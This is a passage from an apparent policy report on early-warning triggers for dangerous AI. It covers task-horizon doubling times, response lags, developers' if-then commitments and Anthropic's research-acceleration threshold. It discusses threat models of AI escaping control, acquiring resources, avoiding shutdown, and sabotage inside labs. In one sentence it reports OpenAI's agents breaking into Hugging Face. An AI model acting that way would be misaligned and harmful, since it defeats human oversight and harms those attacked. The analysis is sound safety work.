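| Developer's upgrade | 12 months | 610 hours (1.7 doublings below) | 198 hours (3.3 below) |
| International agreement | 24 months | 186 hours (3.4 below) | 20 hours (6.7 below) |
| EU-length statute | 39 months | 42 hours (5.6 below) | 1.1 hours (10.8 below) |

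Twelve months for an upgrade is a round figure between the four months OpenAI spent on its emergency measures in 2026 and the twenty months Anthropic spent on ASL-3. The estimate for an agreement is about as long as the Montreal Protocol took, which was unusually quick for a treaty. The estimate for a statute is as long as the EU AI Act took from proposal to entry into force.

At the latest pace, a government has to set its trigger at tasks a tenth as long for each extra year it needs to respond.

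### Which of these triggers have agents already passed?

At the latest pace, agents have already passed two of the three triggers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was close to the one-hour trigger, at 56 minutes on METR's original tasks and 60 on the current ones. OpenAI's o3 was clearly past it two months later. So agents reached the trigger for a statute that takes as long as the EU's at about the time METR introduced the measure. A legislature that reacted at once, in March 2025, would have its law in force in June 2028, roughly when the trend reaches a work-year. But it would have had to start writing a law against loss of control when the best agents still failed half of all one-hour tasks.

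Agents passed the 20-hour trigger in 2026, based on an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 early in the year and the reported 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra in November. If negotiators started in December 2026 and the agreement took two years to enter into force, it would do so in December 2028, seven months late.

The trend does not reach the 200-hour trigger until around the end of May 2027, and with a two-month lag, outsiders would first read about it in late July.

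If horizons go back to doubling every seven months, they have not clearly passed any of the three triggers. But the trigger for the statute is 42 hours, so a legislature that needs 39 months should start about now even at this slower pace.

These figures understate the legislature's response time, because developers of general-purpose models had no duties under the AI Act until a year after it entered into force. At the latest pace, adding that year lowers the trigger to six and a half minutes, about the horizon METR measured for GPT-4o, a model from May 2024. A lower danger level would also lower every trigger. If agents become dangerous at a horizon of one work-month, the developer has to start its upgrade when the horizon reaches 17 hours, a level agents have also passed.

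### What do a lag and a faster trend do to the trigger?

With a three-month lag, the trigger for the developer's upgrade drops from 198 hours to 111 at the latest pace, and from 610 to 453 at the slower one. A lag that long is quite possible. METR warns that it may not measure a model until some time after release because its capacity is limited. The lag can be even longer for unreleased models. One at Anthropic finished training in July and came to light in November.

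A faster trend is a bigger problem. Suppose agents reach 198 hours, the developer starts its 12-month upgrade, and the doubling time then halves to 1.8 months, as it could if the speed-up at Anthropic carries over to task horizons. Agents would reach a work-year after six months, with the upgrade half finished, and ten work-years by the time it was ready. To finish in time, the developer would have had to start when agents reached 20 hours, because halving the doubling time has the same effect on the margin as doubling the response time.

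A later acceleration does less harm. If the doubling time halves six months into the upgrade, agents reach a work-year in month nine.

### Which doubling time should the margin assume?

Nobody knows the future doubling time, so whoever sets a trigger has to choose one from a range. METR's January estimates give very different triggers for a 24-month agreement:

| Doubling time | Trigger |
|---|---|
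| 161 days (slow end of the 95% interval since 2023) | 86 hours |
| 131 days (central estimate since 2023) | 42 hours |
| 107 days (fast end of the same interval) | 18 hours |
| 89 days (estimate since 2024) | 7 hours |

With a 40-hour task horizon, GPT-6 Astra would be less than halfway to the trigger in the first row, almost exactly at it in the second, and far past it in the last two.

Underestimating how fast the horizon grows is the more dangerous mistake. A developer that assumes the horizon doubles every seven months sets its trigger at 610 hours. If it actually doubles every 3.6 months, agents reach a work-year six months after the trigger, halfway through the 12-month upgrade. A developer that assumes 3.6 months when the true figure is seven sets its trigger at 198 hours and has 23 months to finish the upgrade. It has spent money, and perhaps restricted its models, 11 months earlier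 than necessary. The company can recover from that, but a loss of control may be irreversible.

A trigger based on a doubling time of 5.3 months, the midpoint of 3.6 and 7, would sit at about 416 hours. If the fast trend continues, that leaves eight months for an upgrade that takes 12. The margin has to suit the fastest trend that people consider reasonably likely, because a margin based on the average is too small whenever progress is faster than average.

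The record is also a reason not to rely on the slow end. Cotra explains that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a best horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. The reported figure in November was about twice that. A planner who relied on the old trend would have lost a doubling of margin in less than a year.

### When is no trigger low enough?

Shrinking doublings put a ceiling on the warning time, which is 36 months if the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one is 10% shorter. Let d be the length of the first doubling after the trigger, s the share by which each later one is shorter, and R the response time including any lag. The margin is then:

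margin = log(1 − s × R ÷ d) ÷ log(1 − s)

With s at 10%, d at 3.6 months and R at 12, the margin is 3.8 doublings instead of 3.3, so the trigger falls from 198 hours to 139. As R approaches the ceiling, the first bracket approaches zero and the margin grows without limit. If R is at or above the ceiling, no margin is large enough.

| Each doubling is shorter by | Trigger for a 12-month upgrade | Trigger for a 24-month agreement | Trigger for a 39-month statute |
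|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 198 hours | 20 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 10% | 139 hours | 1.5 hours | none |
| 20% | 66 hours | none | none |
| 30% | none | none | none |

These trigger levels are based on the assumption that doubling times start to shrink when the trigger fires. A government that had acted earlier, while doubling times were still long, would have had extra time. One that starts now can't get that time back by setting a lower trigger, so its only options are to respond faster or slow the trend.

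### Is a task horizon the right thing to measure?

A horizon is convenient because it has grown fairly steadily, so people can convert a margin into months. However, it is imprecise where the triggers matter most. Opus 4.6's estimated horizon ranges from about 5 to 66 hours, so whether it would have set off a 20-hour trigger depends on which number the rule uses. Using the upper end would have started the response in early 2026, but it would also have added about two and a half doublings to the margin.

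Changing the test tasks can also set off a trigger by itself. When METR revised its task suite in January, its estimate of o3's time horizon rose from 94 minutes to 121, so a trigger at 100 minutes would have fired even though the model had not changed.

The trigger and the danger level might also be measured on different scales. If agents do much worse on messy real work, as Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, and the danger depends on such work, a trigger on METR's scale could fire long before it is needed. Whoever sets the trigger has to define both with the same kind of task and the same kind of worker.

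Training compute has the shortest lag, since a developer knows how much it plans to use before training begins. But a trigger based on compute alone would have missed the recent acceleration at Anthropic, which METR attributes to other causes.

According to thezvi in *AI #196*, OpenAI has proposed pacing development by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The company would know a model's perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training, before turning the model into an agent. But much of an agent's skill comes from the reinforcement learning that follows, so perplexity could miss important progress.

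Benchmark indices combine many tests, so a fluke on one matters less, but it is less clear what a given score means for real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard the organisation expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of its capabilities index. The choice of tests also matters. Epoch AI found no comparable acceleration on WeirdML V2, a benchmark where models work without external tools, although it had little early data to compare with.

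*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a forum essay, argues more broadly that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, so a small rise in a benchmark score can reflect a large gain in capability, or the reverse. This is a serious problem for measuring how much a model has improved, but it matters less for a trigger, which needs only a predictable time between one level and another. Still, if a stretch of the scale is unusually easy for AI, agents will cross it faster than the margin allows.

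Incidents are the most persuasive signal because they show what agents do outside a test, but they are poor triggers for slow responses. Nobody knows how many doublings separate an attack like the one on Hugging Face from a loss of control, so nobody can work out the margin. An incident could justify a pause that takes effect within days, but waiting for one before passing a statute may leave no margin.

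### Could developers measure the research speed-up directly?

How much AI speeds up AI research is a more direct measure of the danger than most, because a speed-up can shorten the doubling time itself, but it is hard to measure. Anthropic's employees reported being about 12 times as productive with AI. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If 60% of a team with agents is worth as much as the full team without them, the agents multiply the value of each person's work by about 1.7. The companies used different models and asked different questions, but a trigger set at "five times as productive" would have fired at Anthropic and not at OpenAI.

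Experiments could give firmer numbers. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly assigned participants Anthropic's Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

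METR could repeat such a test for each new model. But this test covered only one task, and it compared two AI models rather than work with and without AI. It also measured people's working time, while the pace of a company's research also depends on computers for experiments. Under Cotra's assumption that labour and computing power matter equally, making labour 1.8 times as fast would speed up the search for better algorithms by a factor of the square root of 1.8, or about 1.3.

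Even people with inside access can disagree about whether a company has passed a speed-up threshold. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Every measure has a weakness, so it makes sense to use several. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends following many signals at once and warns that annual assessments could be too slow. It suggests that governments revise their assumptions when agents can complete multiweek software projects alone, or when AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. If "multiweek" means two weeks, or 80 hours, the first threshold is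 4.6 doublings below a work-year. At the latest pace, that gives almost 17 months, which is enough for the developer's upgrade but too little for the agreement. A government that only begins to revise its plans at 80 hours will have less time left when it starts acting on them.

### Davidson's early signs of AI speeding up AI progress

Tom Davidson proposed triggers based on research speed in Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), which he calls a rough research note. His danger threshold is AI that makes a company's software progress three times as fast as it was in 2020–23. Software progress means better algorithms, data and techniques rather than more chips. A company that used to halve the computing power needed for a given model every 12 months would instead halve it every four, reducing it to one-eighth over a year. Davidson compares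 this to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 with no extra training compute. He thinks AI would probably have to automate more than three-quarters of AI research tasks for progress to speed up that much.

He wants companies to watch for two earlier signs:

1. The company makes three years' worth of software progress in 18 months or less, and AI is plausibly the reason. It should measure its progress every two months. Requiring three years' worth makes a lucky streak less likely to set off the alarm. If AI is very likely the cause, one year's progress in six months is enough.
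2. AI can do many research tasks by itself. A company might set ten tasks and argue that a model unable to do five of them won't speed up research much. This test is for a sudden jump, in which the pace goes from normal to triple before the first sign can appear.

A company that sees either sign should pause development unless it already has strong protections. The main ones are security that can stop both a well-resourced state and the company's own best models, monitoring and alignment good enough to keep a misaligned AI from corrupting its successors, and a responsible outside body that approves major decisions. He also suggests, with less emphasis, that companies limit how fast they progress, unless doing so would put them behind a demonstrably less careful rival.

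A pause needs much less margin than the responses in the earlier tables, because a company can stop a training run in days and do the slow protective work during the pause. OpenAI stopped research runs quickly in 2026. But a pause at one company doesn't stop its competitors, so their models may still reach the danger level just as soon.

The first sign also takes a long time to measure. If software progress doubles in speed overnight and stays there, the company needs 18 months to accumulate three years' worth of progress at the old pace. If task horizons also start growing twice as fast, doubling every 1.8 months, they double ten times in those 18 months. The six-month version reduces that to 3.3 doublings, but the company has to be much surer that AI is the cause.

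METR dates Anthropic's faster progress from October 2025, so a rule requiring 18 months of doubled progress would not fire until April 2027. The six-month rule could have fired in April 2026, if anyone had been confident then that AI was causing the speedup. METR now attributes most of the speedup to AI, but thezvi quotes METR's finding that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

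The company may be even closer to Davidson's danger threshold than those dates suggest. METR's twofold figure is for overall capabilities, while Davidson counts only software. Cotra estimates that when the overall pace doubles, software is improving about two and a half to three times as fast, which is at or near Davidson's threshold. The comparison is loose, because Davidson measures the speed-up against progress in 2020–23 and METR against a later period. But if software progress has sped up that much, a company following the 18-month rule could reach the danger threshold before it saw the early sign.

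## How have developers' early-warning triggers worked?

Frontier developers have included early-warning triggers in their policies since 2023, so there is some record of whether the triggers fire on time and how companies respond.

### What is an if-then commitment?

METR, whose name was then ARC Evals, described the idea in September 2023 in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*. A developer decides in advance which capabilities it can handle safely with its present protections. If a model goes beyond them, the developer stops training or deploying until the protections catch up. METR thought a good policy needed five parts:

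- limits, meaning the test results that would make it unsafe to continue
- protections, meaning the measures that keep the risk acceptable up to those limits
- evaluation, meaning tests that catch early signs of the limits
- response, meaning a readiness to pause if the protections are late
- accountability, meaning ways for outsiders to check that the company keeps its word and doesn't rewrite the policy in a rush

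For example, suppose a model could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work for a biological weapon. The developer could not deploy the model, even to its own staff, without safeguards that stop users from getting this help. It also could not develop more models with the same ability until it had security against theft.

Holden Karnofsky, whom METR thanked for help with the framing, called such promises "if-then commitments" in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. If a model has a certain capability, the developer must have certain protections in place or delay its work.

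People who expect a catastrophe can support a commitment to pause if a dangerous capability appears, and so can people who think the worry is premature, since they lose nothing unless it does. But the commitment works only with good tests, and METR was not sure that anyone could build tests that reliably caught early signs without constant false alarms. METR also expected that voluntary commitments would not be enough without regulation.

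METR thought adequate protections might require major scientific advances if AI could automate AI research and quickly become a threat to humanity. It suggested that a company's policy might commit it to pausing indefinitely in that case. Anthropic nearly faced a version of this problem three years later.

### How large were the early margins?

The early policies included safety margins because a company that discovers a dangerous capability in a finished model is acting late. Anthropic measured its margin in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. A new algorithm that gets the same result from half the computing power doubles effective compute. Anthropic designed its first tests to trigger while a model was still about a sixfold increase in effective compute away from having dangerous capabilities.

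Suppose companies use four to five times as much training compute each year, and better algorithms make it go three times as far. Effective compute then grows 12 to 15 times a year, and a sixfold increase takes:

12 × log 6 ÷ log 12 = 8.7 months, or 12 × log 6 ÷ log 15 = 7.9 months

That buffer equals a little over one doubling of the task horizon at the old seven-month pace, and a little over two at the latest pace. If Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, the buffer now lasts about four months.

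The time between tests used up part of this margin. Anthropic planned to test again after every fourfold increase in effective compute. A model that fell just short of setting off a test could have almost four times as much effective compute by the next one, leaving a factor of 1.5, or about two months. The company also planned to test every three months, which would leave five or six months. But the policy was unclear about whether the three-month rule applied during a training run, when effective compute can rise very quickly. In a 90-day run on a fixed number of chips, effective compute rises sixfold in the last 75 days.

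If a model passed one of Anthropic's early tests, the company could also respond without building any protections, by designing a harder test and showing that the model was still below the real limit. This is reasonable when the first test was too easy, and some tests were easy on purpose. For example, one test of whether a model could spread by itself left out the step of registering a misspelled web address. But a company under pressure could use the same rule to raise its trigger each time a model reached it.

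By March 2025 Anthropic had lengthened the interval to six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods or a fourfold increase in effective compute, whichever came first. It had also added a checkpoint that resembles a task-horizon trigger. Once a model could do "a wide range of 2-8 hour software engineering tasks" by itself, Anthropic would begin testing for two more serious thresholds. The lower one was AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and the higher one was AI that could dramatically accelerate progress. At the higher threshold, the company would need at least enough security to protect against state attackers.

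The checkpoint did not specify how often the model had to succeed. METR estimated the task horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at about 12 hours for 50% success and 70 minutes for 80%. The model was therefore above the checkpoint's range at a 50% success rate but below it at 80%.

Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, included evaluations that were supposed to give warning before a model reached a critical level. The company aimed to run them after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. At the growth rates above, a sixfold increase takes eight or nine months, so the three-month rule would usually have come first.

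METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for AI companies that trail the leaders, has two layers of tests. A company starts with cheap benchmarks and sets "pre-hazard" scores well below what human experts achieve. Once a model exceeds one of these scores, the company must run expensive tests for the dangerous capability itself. If it can't confirm within four weeks of starting those tests that its security is good enough, it must halt frontier development. Before each larger training run, it must also convince an outside reviewer that the new model won't cross a dangerous capability level without the right protections.

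The template leaves the scores blank, but its reference figures show how quickly a margin can shrink. On BioLP-Bench, a test about laboratory protocols, the average expert scored 38.4%, OpenAI's GPT-4o 20% and its later model o1 33%. If a company had set its pre-hazard score at GPT-4o's level and then improved as fast as OpenAI did, it would have closed about 70% of the gap to the experts in the seven months between those models. The argument before each training run is probably the template's most useful feature, because the decision comes before the capability exists, which removes the measurement lag.

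### Did METR's forecast for Codex-Max hold?

In November 2025 METR used the horizon trend itself as evidence of safety, in a report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The model had a measured horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. METR wanted an upper limit on what OpenAI might have about six months later, and found one in three steps:

1. It resampled its data many times to get a range of plausible growth rates for OpenAI's models and plausible horizons for Codex-Max.
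2. It assumed that OpenAI might have had an equally good model internally 60 days before the release, and moved the starting point back accordingly.
3. It extended each version of the trend and took the 97.5th percentile, a level that only one projection in forty exceeded.

This calculation gave a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, five times the measured value. METR thought most reasonable variants would stay below 20 hours.

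METR judged that even that level was too low to create two dangers. One was AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast. METR reasoned that checking and correcting an agent's code often takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it, so a tenfold speed-up would require almost complete automation. The other was AI that acquires its own computers and money and avoids shutdown. METR expected this to require agents to be much more reliable than they were, since they did worse in messy real settings than on its tasks. It warned that an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large training run could break the trend.

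The OpenAI models that METR later measured stayed within the limit. GPT-5.2 in December and GPT-5.3-Codex in February both had horizons of about six and a half hours, half the limit. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and its Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours at 80% success in early 2026. METR expected horizons at 50% success to be about four times as long as those at 80%, which would put Mythos Preview at 16 hours, over the limit. METR had made no claim about Anthropic's models, but an official who applied the limit to the whole industry would have been wrong within months.

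The comparison is less clear because METR changed its tasks in January, and the revision raised its estimate for Codex-Max from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 57 minutes. Raising the limit by the same proportion gives nearly 20 hours, which would put Mythos Preview just under it.

METR's claim about research speed went out of date sooner than its reassuring wording suggested. In October 2026, five months after METR's six-month window closed, Anthropic staff reported being 12 times as productive with their best internal model. According to the Indian Express, that was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. Self-reports are weak evidence, but Cotra's rough estimate of the boost was also about tenfold. A forecast like METR's can justify carrying on for six months, but a response that takes longer than six months needs a longer forecast.

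The forecast also depended on OpenAI's assurances, which METR had not verified, about how it had trained and used the model. It left out sabotage inside AI companies, which METR thought could raise the risk of a takeover even if neither of the two dangers had appeared.

### What happened at Anthropic's twofold threshold?

Anthropic changed its threshold for automated research in the policy that took effect in July 2026. According to Cotra, a company crosses the new line, "dramatic acceleration", when two things are true:

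1. It observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
2. AI doing the research is a plausible cause, as opposed to more computing power or other inputs.

METR calls this an early-warning threshold. Crossing it doesn't mean a catastrophe is close, but Anthropic planned to have its strongest security and full internal monitoring ready by then.

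| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 July | Anthropic has models that METR later thinks may have crossed the line |
| 14 August | Anthropic publishes a risk report saying AI has not yet doubled its pace |
| First week of November | In an amended stock-market filing, Anthropic says it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR publishes its review of the risk report and its own estimate of a twofold acceleration |
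| Later | Anthropic says in a new filing that it has crossed the line |

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that, according to Anthropic's public risk report, research was significantly faster but, in the company's view, not twice as fast. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's review of the document, says Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less conviction because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests.

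METR also read a private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), that version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", a statement missing from the public version. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

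METR accepted the low risk rating for the July models but questioned whether the alarm should already have gone off.

Anthropic's amended filing was more open about the difficulty. The company admitted that it had not always noticed large accelerations immediately and might miss them again, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report. It had not yet found that any current model crossed the threshold. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, Sam McCandlish promised a report within weeks on where the company stood relative to its policy, along with new security and safety measures.

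Cotra read METR's findings the next day and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic then said the same, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI is now building AI twice as fast*, an edited podcast episode. The company based its conclusion on the current pace and what it expected from its next models. The only response it gave was that it was evaluating the implications. On 30 November it announced the six-week delay of its newest model.

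### Was the line really crossed?

There are serious arguments that it was not. According to 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Toby Ord objects that Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump. After adjusting for that jump, Anthropic's benchmark scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, answers that METR relied mainly on other evidence, which Anthropic redacted. Outsiders cannot settle this because the evidence that would answer Ord is secret.

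Measured acceleration also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's threshold uses the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much, while METR's baseline is a period when growth may have been unusually slow. If the fastest earlier rate was 20% above METR's baseline, a twofold acceleration on METR's measure would be only 1.67-fold on Anthropic's.

But neither argument makes the August statement a good warning. The company privately estimated that the question was close, and a company that uses a number as an alarm should tell people when that number is near.

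### How much warning was lost?

If Anthropic crossed the threshold by 15 July, 113 days (3.7 months) passed before METR published its findings. In that time, the task horizon would double about once at the latest pace, or about twice if it now doubles every 1.8 months.

The first 30 days, up to the August report, were spent measuring and writing. The other 83 were mostly a matter of interpretation, because Anthropic already had the figures that implied 1.97. The split is not exact, since METR spent most of those 83 days collecting better evidence, some of it about models that did not exist in July. But the public would have known in August if Anthropic had treated a result close to the threshold as a crossing.

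In May 2025, Anthropic had treated doubt in a close call as enough reason to activate ASL-3. Doubt was also enough to trigger OpenAI's response with Astra in August 2026. Anthropic may have acted differently in August 2026 because it is easier for a company to admit that it needs protections it already has. Its classifiers were ready in May 2025, but security against the best-resourced attackers was not ready in August 2026.

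The choice between these two rules can matter more than the measurement lag. METR estimated the speed-up at 1.9 from benchmark scores, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the interval scales with the estimate, its top would reach 2 when the best estimate was only 1.36. Suppose the speed-up had grown evenly from 1 to 2 between October 2025 and October 2026. A rule that fires when the company can't rule out a doubling would have fired in February 2026, almost eight months before one that waits for the best estimate to reach 2. It would also have fired if Ord is right and the threshold has not been crossed.

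Anthropic could have acted sooner even under the July wording, which includes a doubling the company expects. In August, it had grounds to expect a doubling because its estimate was just below two and better models were already in training. The later filing used this kind of forward-looking evidence.

### Can a company hold itself to its own trigger?

Anthropic has rewritten its research threshold as its models have approached it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, observes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that simple definitions have become more detailed ones. The contents page of Anthropic's own risk report lists other changes since February, including a new threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons and new rules on redaction. UA.News reports that the company is considering another update to its policy.

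Some of the rewritten thresholds are an improvement. METR's main objection to Anthropic's February report was that Anthropic had overlooked a speed-up in research short of full automation. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". It accepted that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but largely because of evidence that had appeared after the model's release. A threshold based on the pace of research addresses the main objection. AI mostly assists people at Anthropic, so the 2025 threshold, which required fully replacing an entry-level researcher, might still not have been met.

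Outsiders have to take the company's word for which changes are improvements. Fixing a trigger in advance is supposed to prevent that argument when the company has the most to lose from stopping.

Anthropic changed the trigger and also weakened the response it had promised. Its original policy was a public promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections. Anthropic dropped the promise to pause in version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reasoning is that a careful company that pauses alone may lose the lead to a less careful one.

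METR had anticipated this in 2023. It suggested that a developer might continue past its limits if rivals' work was dangerous enough and the developer had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. But the developer would have to tell its staff, its board and the government that it was invoking the exception and that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic replaced the pledge with regular risk reports, which thezvi says are meant to be candid even when a model is dangerous but adds little to the danger from rivals. These reports are a weaker protection than METR's exception, because the public figure in the August report was more reassuring than the private one.

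Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed the dropped commitment among his criticisms of Anthropic. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz reports that Dario Amodei replied by citing costly decisions, such as delaying Mythos and filtering biological content very strictly. These decisions are evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue for safety. But Anthropic made them at its own discretion, so a government or a rival cannot plan around them as it could around a fixed trigger.

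The commercial pressure is unusually direct in this case because the trigger is met when Anthropic's business plan starts to succeed. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that fails. Mowshowitz also writes that Anthropic won't slow down alone, beyond admitting outside evaluators.

Even when a trigger fires on time, the safeguards it activates can fail. According to the blogger's review of the August report, Anthropic found a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers against chemical and biological weapons. These classifiers were the main new safeguard under ASL-3.

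## What do early triggers cost in false alarms?

A company that treats every close call as a crossed threshold, or a government that sets its trigger several doublings below the danger level, will sometimes prepare for a danger that isn't there. The precautions cost money and delay useful products, and a false alarm may make people slower to act on the next one.

A trigger can fire falsely for three reasons:

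- Noise: the tests put the task horizon above the trigger when the true figure is below it.
- A harmless rise: the horizon really has reached the trigger, but doing longer test tasks doesn't make agents more dangerous.
- A late danger: the danger is real but arrives much later than people assumed, because the trend slows or the danger level is higher than they thought.

If task horizons keep rising, a measurement that is too high triggers an alarm that would have come later anyway. At the latest pace, with horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a reading of twice the true value starts the response 3.6 months too soon. People may keep up precautions for years if the danger comes later than expected, and they gain nothing from those precautions if the rise proves harmless.

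### How much of the margin can noise use up?

The width of an estimate's range, in doublings, is log2(top ÷ bottom). Margins use the same unit, so anyone can compare the two.

| Model | METR's 95% range | Width in doublings | Width in months at the latest pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical older model | half to twice the estimate | 2 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes | 3.5 | 13 |
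| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 to 66 hours | 3.7 | 13 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 8.5 to 55 hours | 2.7 | 10 |

Mythos Preview has a narrower range, but METR calls any measurement above 16 hours on those tasks unreliable. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to eight or 20, which are 1.3 doublings apart. Statistical choices have a smaller effect. In March, for example, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, or a third of a doubling.

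A trigger at 500 hours is two doublings below a danger level of one work-year. If a model scores exactly 500 hours, with an uncertainty range as wide as Opus 4.6's and centred on the score, its true horizon could be anywhere from about 140 to 1,800 hours. The alarm would be almost seven months early if the true horizon were 140 hours, while agents would be about two weeks from the danger level if it were 1,800.

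If measurement errors follow a bell curve when counted in doublings, the width of the range also gives the chance of a premature alarm:

| Width of the 95% range | Chance of firing when the true horizon is one doubling below the trigger | Chance at two doublings below |
|---|---|---|
| 2 doublings | 2.5% | under 0.01% |
| 2.7 doublings | 7% | 0.2% |
| 3.7 doublings | 14% | 1.7% |

These are the chances for one model, but several developers release models every few months. If five models are all one doubling below the trigger and their errors are independent, the widest range gives a 54% chance that at least one sets it off. The errors are not fully independent, because METR gives every model the same tasks and, as METR notes, models tend to do well or badly on the same ones. The true figure is between 14% and 54%.

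### Can the horizon rise without the danger?

An agent that is good at METR's tasks may be much worse at other things that an escape would require. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for work that involves using programs by looking at the screen. If that gap still held for an agent with a 40-hour horizon on software tasks, its horizon on such work would be 24 minutes to an hour. Agents also do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when an automatic test scores it.

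In May 2026, METR's estimate for Mythos Preview alarmed many people online. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that METR's chart did not justify the alarm. The chart covered only software tasks and used a 50% success rate, and there was plenty of room for improvement at success rates of 80% or 95%. He thought much of the recent gain probably came from tools attached to the models, such as code interpreters, rather than from the models themselves. He also noted that Mythos Preview was not far above the trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers a wider range of skills.

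Marcus was right that a 50% score on software tasks doesn't show general intelligence, but agents can do damage without it and without high reliability. Two months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Where the improvement came from also matters little for safety if a misbehaving agent can use the attached tools.

METR's November update gives some support to the idea that task horizons can rise harmlessly, since models were weaker at judgment than at coding. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, was not surprised that they fell short on open-ended tasks. But such weaknesses may only delay the danger. Naam thinks the benchmarks badly overstate what agents can do in real work, but concedes that even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings. At the latest pace, agents would close that gap in two years if their real-world horizons grew as fast as their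 benchmark horizons, which Naam doubts.

An error in the danger level has a similar effect. If agents become dangerous at ten work-years rather than one, a trigger designed to give 12 months of warning gives 24.

### When is a false alarm worth its cost?

Weather forecasters have a simple rule for this, called the cost-loss rule. Let p be the chance of harm, C the cost of acting and L the loss that acting would avoid. People should act when:

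p > C ÷ L

A high share of false alarms doesn't prove that a trigger is badly set. For example, a fruit grower can spend $1,000 on heating an orchard overnight to save a $20,000 crop from frost. Heating is worthwhile whenever the chance of frost is above 5%. Across 100 nights with exactly that chance, heating would cost $100,000, and not heating would lose an expected five crops, also worth $100,000. She would break even by heating every night, although about 95 of the 100 alarms would be false.

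The same rule leads to very different results depending on the precaution against AI. In this invented example, a disaster would cost $500 billion. Extra testing would prevent it only 10% of the time, because somebody still has to act on the results. Restricting access would prevent it 20% of the time, and a three-month pause 50%.

| Action | Cost | Loss avoided | Act if the chance of harm is above |
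|---|---|---|---|
| Extra testing | $10 million | $50 billion | 0.02% |
| Restricting access | $1 billion | $100 billion | 1% |
| Three-month pause | $10 billion | $250 billion | 4% |

If the chance of harm is 0.1% when agents reach a 40-hour horizon and grows in proportion to the horizon, testing becomes worthwhile at 8 hours, restricting access at 400 and a pause at 1,600. At the latest pace, horizons would take 28 months to grow from 8 hours to 1,600, so a single trigger at 8 hours would start the pause 28 months too soon, and one at 1,600 would delay the extra testing by as long. Separate triggers make more sense, with cheaper actions due earlier and more expensive ones later.

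Grading the response also limits the harm from noise. With an uncertainty range as wide as Opus 4.6's, a reading of 1,600 hours could mean a true horizon of anything from 440 to 5,800 hours, and a chance of harm between 1.1% and 14%. Testing would be right anywhere in that range, though a pause might be a mistake at the bottom of it. Testing is also cheap for a frontier developer, though not for a non-profit. Lee calculates that METR would pay a programmer at least $8,000 to attempt a single 160-hour task.

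The definition of p depends on how long the response takes. For a frost heater, p is the chance of frost tonight, but for a 12-month security upgrade, it has to be the chance that the danger arrives before an upgrade started later would be ready. The rule also leaves out the value of waiting to learn more. Including it means that p must be higher to justify expensive actions that are hard to undo.

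### What have precautions cost so far?

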